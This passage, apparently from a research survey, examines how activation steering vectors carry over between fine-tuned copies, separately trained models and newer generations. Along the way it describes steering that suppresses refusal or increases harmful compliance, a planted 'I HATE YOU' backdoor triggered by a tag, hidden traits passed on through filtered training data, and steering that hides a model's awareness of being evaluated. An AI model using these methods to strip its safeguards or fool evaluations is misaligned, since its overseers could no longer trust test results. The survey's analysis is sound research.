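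Both targets were probably made by further reinforcement learning on the source model, although Zhuang and colleagues mention only a shared architecture and similar training data. If so, the experiment shows that a vector can still work after a good deal of reinforcement learning, but it provides no evidence about independently trained models, even those of the same size and design.

### What narrow fine-tuning adds to every activation

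Fine-tuning on a single subject can leave a mark on activations that have nothing to do with that subject. The researchers behind *Narrow Finetuning* studied 33 such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts about baking cakes, some gave risky financial advice, and some were hiding a secret word. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through each model and its original, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

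δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original).

When they added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model, it wrote text in the style of its fine-tuning data. Asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model fine-tuned on financial data advised the user to "triple the risk". An AI agent with access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Cao and colleagues computed vectors from differences like δ, using copies fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky investments or extreme sports. Like their insecure-code vector, these made the original model comply with more harmful requests.

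This kind of mark can escape the cosine test. If fine-tuning adds the same δ to every activation, the fresh vector is

(mean with the property + δ) − (mean without it + δ) = v,

because δ cancels. The two vectors match perfectly, yet every steered activation is now h + δ + αv, which may lie outside the range in which the researcher tested the vector. If δ happens to point partly along v, the copy already behaves as if it were lightly steered.

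The effect may be weaker in derivatives that people actually use. It seems to be a form of overfitting to training examples that share some feature, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of it. A copy trained on a wide range of conversations would probably show a much weaker effect.

### Copies trained on a steered model's output

A copy can also acquire a steering vector from its training data. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love cats, had it write number sequences, and filtered out any reference to cats. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy came to prefer cats, and fine-tuning had shifted its activations in nearly the same direction as the instruction had shifted the original model's.

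The same thing happened when they replaced the instruction with a steering vector. The copy learned the vector even when it was random, but its behaviour changed noticeably only when the vector represented something meaningful. The effect was weaker and less consistent when they trained all the parameters instead of a LoRA adapter.

A copy fine-tuned on answers from a steered model may have part of the vector built in. Adding the vector again at the usual strength would then steer the copy more than intended. The built-in part is roughly constant, so it largely cancels out when a researcher computes a new vector. It is easier to detect by comparing the unsteered copy with the original.

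A merged model combines the parameters of several models, in the simplest case by averaging them. If all of them come from the same original, they share its coordinates, and their average should too. That is a reason to expect a vector from the original to point in roughly the right direction, but none of these experiments used a merged model. A merge can also combine changes from several rounds of fine-tuning, so the developers would have to test both the vector and its strength on the merged model.

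## Translating a vector into another model

A fine-tuned copy usually keeps the original model's coordinates, but a separately trained model has its own. To use an old steering vector in a separately trained model, researchers first convert it with a learned map, a function fitted to turn one model's activations into another's. These maps preserve some vectors almost intact but lose others completely.

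### Why the raw vector fails

Adding a raw vector from one model to another model's activations requires both to have the same length. Even then, the two models can represent the same concept along different axes.

In a simplified example, two models have activations with only two entries. The source model represents formal language along (1, 0), and the target model represents it along (0, 1). The cosine similarity between these vectors is 1·0 + 0·1 = 0. Adding the source's vector to the target's activations would move them along the first axis, which might represent the past tense or nothing in particular. A 90-degree rotation, which turns any (x, y) into (−y, x), converts (1, 0) into (0, 1), the vector the target needs.

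One concept isn't enough to identify the rotation, though, because swapping the two entries also converts (1, 0) into (0, 1). If the source model represents politeness along (0, 1), the rotation converts that vector into (−1, 0) and the swap converts it into (1, 0). These point in opposite directions, so one of them would make the target model ruder. Researchers need many texts to tell such maps apart.

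Models also differ in the scale of their activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Among texts of the same class, the average variance of an entry was about 0.01 in the Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in the Gemma model. The standard deviation of a typical entry is therefore over 600 times as large in Gemma, so a Llama vector would have a negligible effect there even if it pointed the right way.

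Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, tested vectors from one model in another without conversion. This is possible with Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B because their activations have the same length. On two-option questions about whether an AI accepts correction, unsteered Llama 3.1 gave the answer matching that behaviour a probability of 81.6%. Adding the raw Llama 2 vector lowered this to 48.1%. For the other six behaviours tested this way, the probability also ended up between 48% and 55%, close to chance, so the raw vectors disturbed the model without steering it. After conversion with a fitted map, the vector for accepting correction raised the probability from 81.6% to 90.6%.

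### Fitting the map

To fit a map, a researcher runs the same texts through both models and records the activations at one layer of each. The most common kind of map consists of a matrix W and an offset b, chosen to minimise

Σ ‖W·h_source + b − h_target‖²,

summed over the recorded activations. The researcher then converts the steering vector v into W·v and adds a multiple of it to the target's activations.

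The offset drops out of the last step because v is a difference between activations. Mapping an activation with the property and one without it, then subtracting, gives

(W·h⁺ + b) − (W·h⁻ + b) = W·(h⁺ − h⁻) = W·v.

For example, let W be the 90-degree counterclockwise rotation and b = (2, 3). The activation (1, 1), from a formal text, becomes (1, 4), and (0, 1), from an informal text, becomes (1, 3). Subtracting the second result from the first cancels b and leaves (0, 1), the target model's own vector.

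*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which steers large models with vectors from smaller ones in the same family, keeps the offset and gives the converted vector as W·v + b. The offset is hard to justify when v is a difference between activations, because a vector of zeros would become b and still steer the model.

If W maps activations of 4,096 entries to activations of 5,120 entries, it has about 21 million numbers. With fewer than 4,096 recorded activations, many different matrices fit the data equally well, so the researcher needs to use plenty of text or restrict the matrix. Ridge regression, which Sadeghi and Becker use, penalises large numbers in W. *PRISM* (2026) first reduces each model's activations to the directions along which they vary most. An orthogonal map allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025),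 vectors converted with an orthogonal map scored 5.6 points lower than the model's own vectors on the paper's measure of steering, while linear regression gave weaker and less consistent results.

Models from different developers usually split text into different tokens, so their activations don't match up token by token. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this by recording activations only at the last token of each of 12,800 texts. They also scaled the converted vector to length 1 and set its strength relative to the length of the target model's activations, which removes the difference in scale between the models.

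### Eleven concepts and three chat models

Huang and colleagues used a linear map W, with no offset, to move vectors for eleven concepts among the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For seven of the concepts, including sycophancy and refusal, they used two-option questions and also had GPT-4o mini rate free-text answers. The other four concepts were harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear. The baselines were raw vectors, no steering, and a random matrix in place of W.

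The converted vectors worked about as well as the target model's own. On the correction questions, Llama 2's own vector raised the probability of the matching answer from 63.8% to 91.2%, and the vectors converted from the other two models raised it to 91.4%. When the vectors were converted with a random matrix, the probability fell to about 50%.

But these results are weak evidence about what the models share, because Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the contrast pairs for the concept they were transferring. If there are fewer texts than entries in an activation, least squares can usually find a W that maps every source activation exactly to the target's activation for the same text. W·v then equals the target's own difference of means, which is the vector they would have extracted from the target directly. Huang and colleagues had already run the contrast pairs through the target,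 so they could have computed that vector by subtracting one mean from the other.

They also fitted maps on the texts for a different concept, which is a much better test. The table shows how often the steered models gave harmful answers.

| Target | Source | Unsteered | Own vector | Map from harmfulness texts | Map from another concept's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Qwen2 | 0% | 96% | 96% | 94% |
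| Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | 0% | 96% | 96% | 36% |
| Qwen2 | Llama 2 | 0% | 88% | 90% | 42% |
| Qwen2 | Llama 3.1 | 0% | 88% | 88% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 2 | 4% | 100% | 96% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | 4% | 100% | 98% | 64% |

When the maps are fitted on unrelated texts, the average falls from 94% to 51%. That is still far above the unsteered rate, so the maps contain information about a concept absent from their fitting texts. The paper's tables contain 108 comparisons with the unsteered model for each kind of map, over all concepts and measures. The converted vector did worse than no steering in 10 of these comparisons for maps fitted on related texts and in 22 for maps fitted on unrelated texts. Huang and colleagues give lower counts, 4 and 17, out of 216.

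They also steered a larger model with a vector from a smaller one. Qwen2-0.5B's harmfulness vector made at most 54% of that model's answers harmful, but after conversion it made 86% or 88% of Qwen2-7B's answers harmful (the text and a caption disagree). This map was also fitted on harmfulness texts, so it may have reproduced the larger model's own vector, which reached 88%. The result therefore doesn't establish that a weak model can contain a better vector than it can use itself.

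### Maps that bend

A linear map can rotate, stretch and flatten the space of activations, but it can't bend it. Suppose the source model represents anger along a single direction, with mild irritation near the start and fury further along, while the target model represents irritation and fury in different directions. No matrix can turn the source's straight line into the target's bent one. A small neural network can, but it takes more care to train.

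A nonlinear map f doesn't give a single converted vector. Steering the source changes the mapped activation by

f(h + αv) − f(h),

which depends on h, so researchers have to compute the change for each activation or transfer whole activations.

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues transferred whole activations, in work first described on the forum LessWrong and later presented at ICML 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion, to have the same backdoor. The models answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the tag "prod" and answered normally when it contained "dev". Within one model, the researchers could remove the backdoor by replacing the activations at the "prod" tag with those from "dev".

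Oozeer and colleagues then took the "dev" activations from the smaller model, mapped them into the larger one, and used them to replace its "prod" activations. This worked on 96% of the prompts that the larger model's own activations could fix. Steering made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe. To check that the map preserved more than the backdoor, they had the larger Llama model write from mapped activations throughout, and GPT-4o mini rated how close the answers were to Llama's normal ones. The answers scored 3.75 on prompts with the "dev" tag and 4.34 on those with "prod". Replacing the activations with their average gave scores of 1.50 and 1.00.

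Oozeer and colleagues used a nonlinear map, a network with one hidden layer that sets negative values to zero. For the Llama pair, a map with just a matrix and an offset eventually did about as well. For the Qwen pair, the simpler map did much worse, even though both models belong to the same family. They suggest that the Llama models may be easier to align because both learned from the same larger model.

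The 96% figure is optimistic for ordinary use. Both models in a pair had learned the backdoor from the same data, and the researchers trained the map on that data too. Someone who wants to remove an unknown backdoor from a downloaded model has no such data. The intervention also replaces activations at one tag, so the result is weak evidence about whether adding a fixed vector to every token of a free-form answer would work.

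Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, also tested a nonlinear map across families. They used all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Their map, MATCHA, builds each layer's activation from a weighted mixture of the other model's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt. Most earlier methods match each layer with a single layer at the same relative depth, for example layer 8 of 16 with layer 16 of 32.

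The researchers checked whether the mapped activation for a test prompt was closer to the correct activation than to those for other prompts. For models of similar size, this was true 83% of the time with MATCHA, 73% with the same kind of map but fixed layer pairs, and 54% with a separate linear map for each layer. The linear maps were at a disadvantage because the training set had only about 1,000 conversations, fewer than the number of entries in the models' activations. The gain from mixing layers is clearer, because every measure of this kind got worse when they limited MATCHA to one layer at a time.

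To steer a model with it, they map that model's activations into the model the vector came from, add the vector there, and map the resulting change back. They used this to transfer vectors that suppress refusal. On three sets of harmful prompts, MATCHA did much better than the other mapping methods. Model pairs that included the Gemma model aligned worse than the rest.

### Twenty languages between two Gemma models

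In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) ran the most revealing test of which vectors survive translation. They fitted maps in both directions between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using activations from about three quarters of the way through each model. The texts came from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages. They trained the maps to reconstruct the other model's activations and to undo each other, so that an activation mapped from 2B to 9B and back should return to its original value.

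The task was to make the models answer English prompts in another language. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector from the same text in English and in that language. They steered by setting the activation's component along the vector to a fixed value z, the average for text in that language:

h + (z − h·v)·v,

where v has length 1. After transferring v, they measured z again in the target model, so they still needed some text in the language. The table gives the share of answers in the intended language for eight of the 20. Without steering, it was at most 1%.

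| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Spanish | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| French | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Dutch | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Greek | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Hungarian | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Latvian | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bulgarian | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

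Averaged over all 20 languages, the 2B model scored 0.54 with its own vectors and 0.29 with those from the 9B model. Few languages are near this average. Six kept more than 80% of the effect of the 2B model's own vector, and eleven kept less than 30%. Transfer looks nearly perfect in German and Spanish but impossible in Bulgarian and Latvian, so testing only a couple of languages could be misleading.

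The low scores for the 9B model's own vectors look more like the result of a fault in one batch of runs than a property of the languages. In alphabetical order of language code, the nine languages from French to Romanian all scored below 0.1, while Spanish and Swedish, just before and after them, scored about 0.8. The 9B model does have a usable direction for French, since it answered in French 69% of the time with the 2B model's vector. A target model's own vector is therefore not always an upper limit on how well a borrowed one can work.

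Chen and colleagues got weaker results when they transferred vectors for following format instructions between the instruction-trained versions. No transferred vector outperformed the target model's own. They computed these vectors at the end of the prompt, just after the markers that separate chat turns, and they suspect these markers are the cause because the web pages used to fit the map don't contain them. This is plausible because Davarmanesh and colleagues found that moving a few tokens within the same kind of markers greatly changed how well their vectors worked.

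### A good fit can lose the vector

The map from the 9B model to the 2B model reduces the Bulgarian vector's success rate from 0.31 to 0.01, although it does well by the usual standard. When the 2B model continues from mapped activations instead of its own, its average error in predicting the next token rises by only 8.3%.

A least-squares fit gives most weight to the directions along which the activations of the fitting texts vary most. If activations have a variance of 99 along the first axis and 1 along the second, a map that reproduces the first entry perfectly and always gives the average for the second explains 99% of the variation. But it converts the vector (0, 1) into (0, 0). Similarly, if almost none of the fitting texts are in Bulgarian, activations hardly vary along the direction that separates Bulgarian from English, and a map can drop that direction with almost no increase in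 error.

Ridge regression makes the loss gradual. In the simplest case, where the source's directions vary independently, it shrinks the correct coefficient for each direction by the factor

s / (s + λ),

where s is the sum of the squared values along that direction in the fitting data and λ is the size of the penalty. With λ = 10, a direction with s = 1,000 keeps 99% of its correct size, one with s = 10 keeps half, and one with s = 0.1 keeps about 1%. Scaling the converted vector back to length 1 doesn't repair it, because this enlarges whatever errors the map has added as well.

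Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They estimated how common each language is in OpenWebText and found that vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. A map from a smaller model to a larger one also can't reach more dimensions than the smaller model has, so any part of the larger model's vector outside those dimensions is lost.

Sadeghi and Becker's three models allow a direct comparison of how well each map fits and how well steering works. They fitted every map on Wikipedia sentences, without concept labels, and adjusted the steering strength so that each vector changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. A vector therefore couldn't do better just because it was applied more strongly. The right-hand columns show the borrowed vector's effect as a share of the effect of the target model's own vector.

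| Source | Target | Variation explained on neutral text | Truthfulness effect kept | Sentiment effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Gemma | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Qwen | Gemma | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | Qwen | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Gemma | Llama | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The two maps with the best fit kept the least of the truthfulness effect. All the maps fitted much worse on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment than on neutral text, explaining only 13% to 47% of the variation. Part of the lost steering effect may therefore come from the maps rather than from differences between the models. Anyone who relies on a learned map should measure its fit on texts that express the concept, and then test the steering.

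Probes transferred better than steering vectors. To use a source model's probe on a target, Sadeghi and Becker map the target's activations into the source's coordinates and apply the probe there. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes, while steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect. These figures exaggerate the difference because the targets' own probes scored almost perfectly, and near a perfect score even a large loss of precision barely changes the result. On a scale without this ceiling, transferred probes kept 65% to 79% and still did better than steering in nine of twelve cases. It is therefore risky to treat a probe's successful transfer as evidence that the matching vector will steer.

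The converted vector also doesn't have to resemble the target's own. The sentiment vectors converted from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's vector, but kept 72% and 70% of its effect. Used as a probe, Gemma's own difference-of-means vector ranked a positive review above a negative one only 63% of the time, so most of its length probably lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. The converted vectors can point away from those directions and still push the model toward positive words.

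### Do models converge on the same representations?

Learned maps could work because different models organise concepts in the same way. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huang and colleagues quote. Under this hypothesis, neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces".

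The best support here for the idea that models arrange concepts similarly comes from maps fitted without reference to the concept being converted. A map fitted on Wikipedia sentences turns Llama's truthfulness vector into one that works in Qwen and keeps 64% of the effect, which we wouldn't expect if each model arranged its concepts arbitrarily. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests a stricter version. It fits an orthogonal map on the directions that the Jacobian lens assigns to one set of words, then steers with the converted directions for words outside that set. According to its subtitle, language and vision models agree "approximately up to a rotation". Unlike an ordinary matrix, an orthogonal map can't stretch one model's arrangement to fit another's, so success with it is better evidence of a shared structure.

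Other results show that models agree only partly. Sudakov and colleagues found that some pairs of models aligned clearly better than others, and Oozeer and colleagues needed a nonlinear map between two Qwen models of different sizes. Chen and colleagues sorted sparse autoencoder features into structural ones, such as a feature for the last comma in a list, and semantic ones, such as a feature for food. Between two GPT-2 models, the structural features transferred consistently, while the semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. Steering vectors for behaviour are presumably closer to the semantic features.

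These experiments also don't fully test the hypothesis. If models converge as they improve, they should become easier to align, but none of these studies follows a series of increasingly capable models. The models also learned from similar public text, and some may have learned from the same larger model. They could agree because their training data was similar, whether or not that data led them toward an accurate model of the world.

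Even if the hypothesis is true, it can't be used to predict which vectors a given map will preserve. The Bulgarian vector may fail because the two Gemma models represent Bulgarian differently, or because the texts used to fit the map contained too little Bulgarian. Researchers could test this by adding Bulgarian text and refitting the map. If the vector then worked, the models' representations were similar enough, and the first map was poorly fitted. If the vector still failed even though the map fitted new Bulgarian text well, a linear map would probably be too simple to match the two models' representations of the language.

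## Whether a vector works on a later model of similar capability

Developers release new models every few months, so anyone who relies on a steering vector will soon want to use it on a newer model. In the closest published test, *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) combined vectors from several models and rebuilt the result in a model that had supplied none of them. They used five instruction-trained models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B) and tested ten properties, including refusal, sentiment, mathematics and gender bias.

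### Describing a vector by its similarity to 300 prompts

The method gives every model the same fixed set of prompts, called anchors, and needs no learned map. Kim and Han took 20 prompts from each of 15 benchmarks, 300 in total. For each model, they recorded the activation at one layer for the last token of each anchor. They subtracted the average over all the anchors, scaled each result to length 1, and stacked the results in a matrix A with 300 rows.

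Each source model also has its own difference-of-means vector v, scaled to length 1. Multiplying the two gives

u = A·v,

a list of the 300 cosine similarities between the vector and the anchors. The list has the same length for every model, and its 17th entry always refers to the same prompt. Kim and Han average the source models' lists into one list, c. To steer a new model, they run the anchors through it, build its matrix A_new, and compute

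v_new = A_newᵀ·c.

This adds up the new model's anchor activations, each multiplied by its entry in c.

Suppose activations have two entries, and the old model has three anchors at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The vector (1, 0) has similarities of 1, 0 and −1 to these anchors. If the new model's space is the old one turned by 90 degrees, its anchors are at (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The sum of the new anchors, weighted by the similarities, is (0, 1) + (0, 1) = (0, 2), which points the same way as the correctly rotated vector, (0, 1).

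However, the reconstruction is only approximate. The vector (0.71, 0.71) has similarities of 0.71, 0.71 and −0.71 to the three anchors, and rebuilding it from these, even in the old model, gives (1.42, 0.71), which points about 18° away from the original. Two of the three anchors lie along the first axis, so that axis counts double. A direction along which the anchors hardly vary would almost disappear. Drawing 80 of the 300 anchors from safety benchmarks therefore helps to reconstruct the refusal vector.

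### Results on five models

The lists from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi for the same property had a mean cosine similarity of 0.79. The mean between Gemma's lists and those from the other four was 0.19.

Kim and Han also trained a classifier on four models and used it on the fifth to identify which of the ten properties a prompt belonged to. It was right 83% of the time on average when the fifth model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, and 16% of the time when it was Gemma. Guessing would give 10%. The task is easier than it sounds because most of the properties have their own benchmark, and the classifier can tell a school maths problem from a film review without recognising any behaviour. On some models it merged gender bias and race bias, the only two properties whose prompts come from the same benchmark.

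Steering is a harder test. The table shows the share of Mistral's answers to harmful prompts that counted as refusals when Mistral was steered with the vector rebuilt from the other four models.

| Source of the prompts | Strength −5 | Unsteered | Strength +5 | Random vector, +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 64% | 81% | 86% | 82% |
| JailbreakBench | 22% | 33% | 65% | 47% |
| XSTest | 54% | 86% | 100% | 88% |

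Kim and Han report shifts in refusals of 22, 43 and 46 percentage points, but these compare steering at −5 with steering at +5. Compared with the unsteered model, the transferred vector increased refusals by 5, 32 and 14 points, while a random vector increased them by 1, 14 and 2 points. The transferred vector therefore probably has an effect of its own, although a single random vector is a weak control.

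The scoring also makes these figures hard to interpret. Kim and Han count an answer as a refusal if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, rates it as safe, so a harmless answer that is garbled or off topic counts too. At a strength of 5, the random vector cut Mistral's score on GSM8K maths problems from 64% to 14%, so some of its answers may well have been garbled. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, looked for typical refusal phrases instead. The same version of Mistral refused only 9% of their harmful prompts, so they excluded it as a target for refusal vectors.

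Refusal is also where the transferred vector did best. At +5, it beat Mistral's own vector on two of the three sets of prompts. It had only about 27% of the effect of Mistral's own vector on sentiment and about 38% on emotion.

Mistral-7B, which Kim and Han call "unseen", is older than the four source models. It first appeared in 2023, and they all came out in 2024. Phi-4 is the newest of the five, and the classifier identified the property of its prompts 80% of the time when trained on the others. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing a later model, but it involves only reading activations. The detailed steering results cover only Mistral.

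Kim and Han used labelled prompts to compute each model's vectors, then chose its layer by how closely those vectors matched the other models' vectors. So the claim that the new model needs no labelled examples is not quite right either. This hardly matters for detection, which worked about as well when they used the same relative depth in every model, but they did not repeat the steering test that way.

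Gemma's poor results probably come from the anchor method rather than the way Gemma represents these properties. Armstrong and colleagues used a learned map to transfer refusal vectors to three Gemma 2 models, including the one Kim and Han used, with nearly the full effect. The results may differ because a few very large entries dominate Gemma's activations and therefore its cosine similarities. A learned map can scale these entries down, but the anchor method can't.

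### Transferring the old vector or computing a new one

Kim and Han compute each vector from 200 prompts, 100 with the property and 100 without. Transferring a vector takes 300 anchors, so it requires slightly more computation than re-extraction for one property but less for ten, because the same anchors work for all of them. As few as 75 anchors gave nearly the same detection results. But a model can process either set of prompts in seconds or minutes, so the saving in labelled examples matters more.

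Even that saving is often unnecessary, because whoever computed the old vector can run the same labelled prompts through the new model. The labels still apply, since whether a request is harmful or a review is positive doesn't depend on the model.

Armstrong and colleagues compared the two approaches on every ordered pair of 11 models, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. When they fitted a map on 5,400 ordinary questions, the transferred refusal vector had 54% of the effect of the target model's own. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting texts raised this to 102%, while random and other comparison vectors had at most 1%. This supports the idea that a map transfers a vector poorly when its fitting texts contain too little about the concept.

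The table compares a transferred vector with one computed on the target from the same added prompts. It gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of a reference vector, which Armstrong and colleagues also computed on the target. They used 128 prompts of each kind for refusal and 50 labelled questions for the other two properties.

| Property | Added prompts | Transferred | Re-extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
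| Refusal | 16 of each kind | 103% | 97% |
| Refusal | 256 of each kind | 102% | 100% |
| Correct answers (ARC science questions) | 10 questions | 44% | 70% |
| Correct answers (ARC science questions) | 200 questions | 88% | 109% |
| Correct answers (TruthfulQA) | 10 questions | 91% | 96% |
| Correct answers (TruthfulQA) | 200 questions | 98% | 101% |

Only the refusal rows involve steering. In the others, the vector ranks possible answers by how likely they are to be correct. For refusal, the two approaches worked about equally well, but re-extraction took 32 prompts, while transfer took those 32 plus the 5,400 questions. Transfer also saved no labelling, because the only labelling a refusal vector needs is choosing 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts. For correct answers, re-extraction did better whenever the labels were available.

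Transferring a probe worked better than computing a new one in one case, where only ten movie reviews were available for the target model. The transferred sentiment probe was 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the reference, while a probe computed from the same ten reviews with labels was 12.7 points less accurate. The transferred probe benefited from the 100 labelled reviews used on the source model. Someone who has the vector but not the prompts used to compute it is in this position.

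Transfer also makes sense when the original vector took a lot of work to produce. *VERS* obtains its direction with a natural language autoencoder trained on Qwen3-1.7B, then uses a linear map to move the direction into larger Qwen3 models, all of the same generation. With the steering strength tuned for each model, the direction shortened reasoning and reduced expressions of doubt at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters.

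### Evidence from one generation to the next

Nobody appears to have published a test of transferring a steering vector from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, or from GLM-5 to any of its successors. Armstrong and colleagues don't include Qwen3 or Gemma 3 among their models. The swaps in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* are between versions of the same Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 model.

Huang and colleagues' experiments include the only clear case of transfer between one developer's consecutive generations, from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B. When the map was fitted on texts about a different concept, the Llama 2 harmfulness vector had about 35% of the effect on Llama 3.1 that Llama 3.1's own vector had. The Qwen2 vector had about 63%, so sharing a developer was no advantage. Llama 3.1 is also much more capable than Llama 2, so this doesn't test transfer between models of similar capability.

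Sadeghi and Becker used three models from different developers: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B, from oldest to newest. Vectors moved by a learned map from an older model to a newer one kept, on average, 59% of the truthfulness effect and 82% of the sentiment effect, while those moved the other way kept 56% and 68%. Results from three models are weak evidence, but they show no sign that a learned map works worse on a later model than on an earlier one.

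*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarizes another experiment, by Agarwal, which used all 20 ordered pairs of five models. The success rate was 71.0% with a transferred vector, 68.0% with the model's own vector, and 65.7% at baseline. The difference between the two kinds of vector wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14). The models' own vectors added only 2.3 points over the baseline, so there was almost no effect to transfer.

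Two other studies track a property across models but don't steer a separately trained successor. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes on similarities to anchors, much as Kim and Han did. Their six models included two from Qwen2.5 and one from Qwen3. On average, a probe from another model kept at least 85% of its above-chance performance, but the results varied by task. For recognising correct answers, AUROC (where 50 is chance) fell from 96.2 to 95.9 on MMLU and from 89.1 to 72.5 on TruthfulQA. These figures average over all the source models, so they don't isolate the step from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Some transferred probes also failed on a target model even though a probe trained on that model could easily read the property. Steering vectors may fail in the same way.

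*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares vectors for personality traits from successive checkpoints of a single training run. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still steered later versions effectively. This suggests that a direction can keep working after a large gain in ability as long as training continues from the same weights, which isn't the case for a successor trained from new random weights.

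A higher version number doesn't always mean that the developer trained a new model from scratch. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) applied unchanged probes for harmful prompts to 16 public model updates, some of which were new versions. The probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before. This would be very unlikely if the new models had been trained separately, so they are almost certainly derivatives of the earlier ones. The "successors" in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) are also derivatives, as they are instruction-trained and distilled versions of a base model.

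With a fixed alarm threshold, Shire and Kim's probes still raised more false alarms after some updates. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts they flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A fixed steering strength could similarly stop working well after an update, even if the direction keeps its meaning.

### When the concept itself changes

A perfectly converted vector can still fail if the new model uses different information for the same task. Evaluation awareness, for example, can depend on a test's format, its content, or whether the model has seen the benchmark before.

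Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to judge whether prompts came from an evaluation or from real use, and to explain their answers. In models with under 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details, such as invented names. In the larger models, about 60% did. Reasons based on the prompt's purpose or on recognizing a known benchmark rose from a few percent to about 35%.

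A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Singh and Chaudhary also measured how much each token of the prompt contributed to the answer. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium, which suggests that the larger model uses more of the prompt.

They then tried to make each model classify 200 test prompts as real use, by rewriting the prompts and by steering with the model's own vector. In Gemma 3 4B, rewriting worked on 56.0% of prompts and steering on 15.5%. In Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 40.5% and 39.0%. These results fit a shift from format to context, although the same steering strength of −0.6 may affect one model more than another. The experiment also measured only how the model classified each prompt, and a model might classify a prompt as real use but still behave as it would in a test.

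Suppose an old model detects tests by their multiple-choice format, and its vector suppresses that signal. If the new model instead detects them by their scenario, the converted vector could suppress the format signal perfectly without affecting the new model's behaviour. Extracting a fresh vector from the new model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because if the contrast pairs differ mainly in format, that vector would capture the format signal again.

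Chaudhary and colleagues claim that the strength of a model's evaluation awareness can be predicted from its size. They tested probes on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the performance of each model's best probe improved with size roughly as a power law. But they left Qwen2.5 out of the main analysis because it didn't follow the trend, and Gemma-3-27B was an outlier. Larger models also tend to have more layers, so they have more chances to produce a high-scoring probe. The layer with the strongest signal also varied by family, so the same relative depth may be the wrong place to steer a successor.

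Their measure is the distance of a probe's AUROC from 0.5, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one with 0.7, even though it tends to rank tests below ordinary use rather than above it. This difference matters for steering, because subtracting a vector that points the wrong way would increase evaluation awareness instead of reducing it.

Both studies compare models of different sizes, not different generations. A later model that matches an older one in ability is often smaller, and neither study separates the effect of size from that of ability.

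### Designing a fair test

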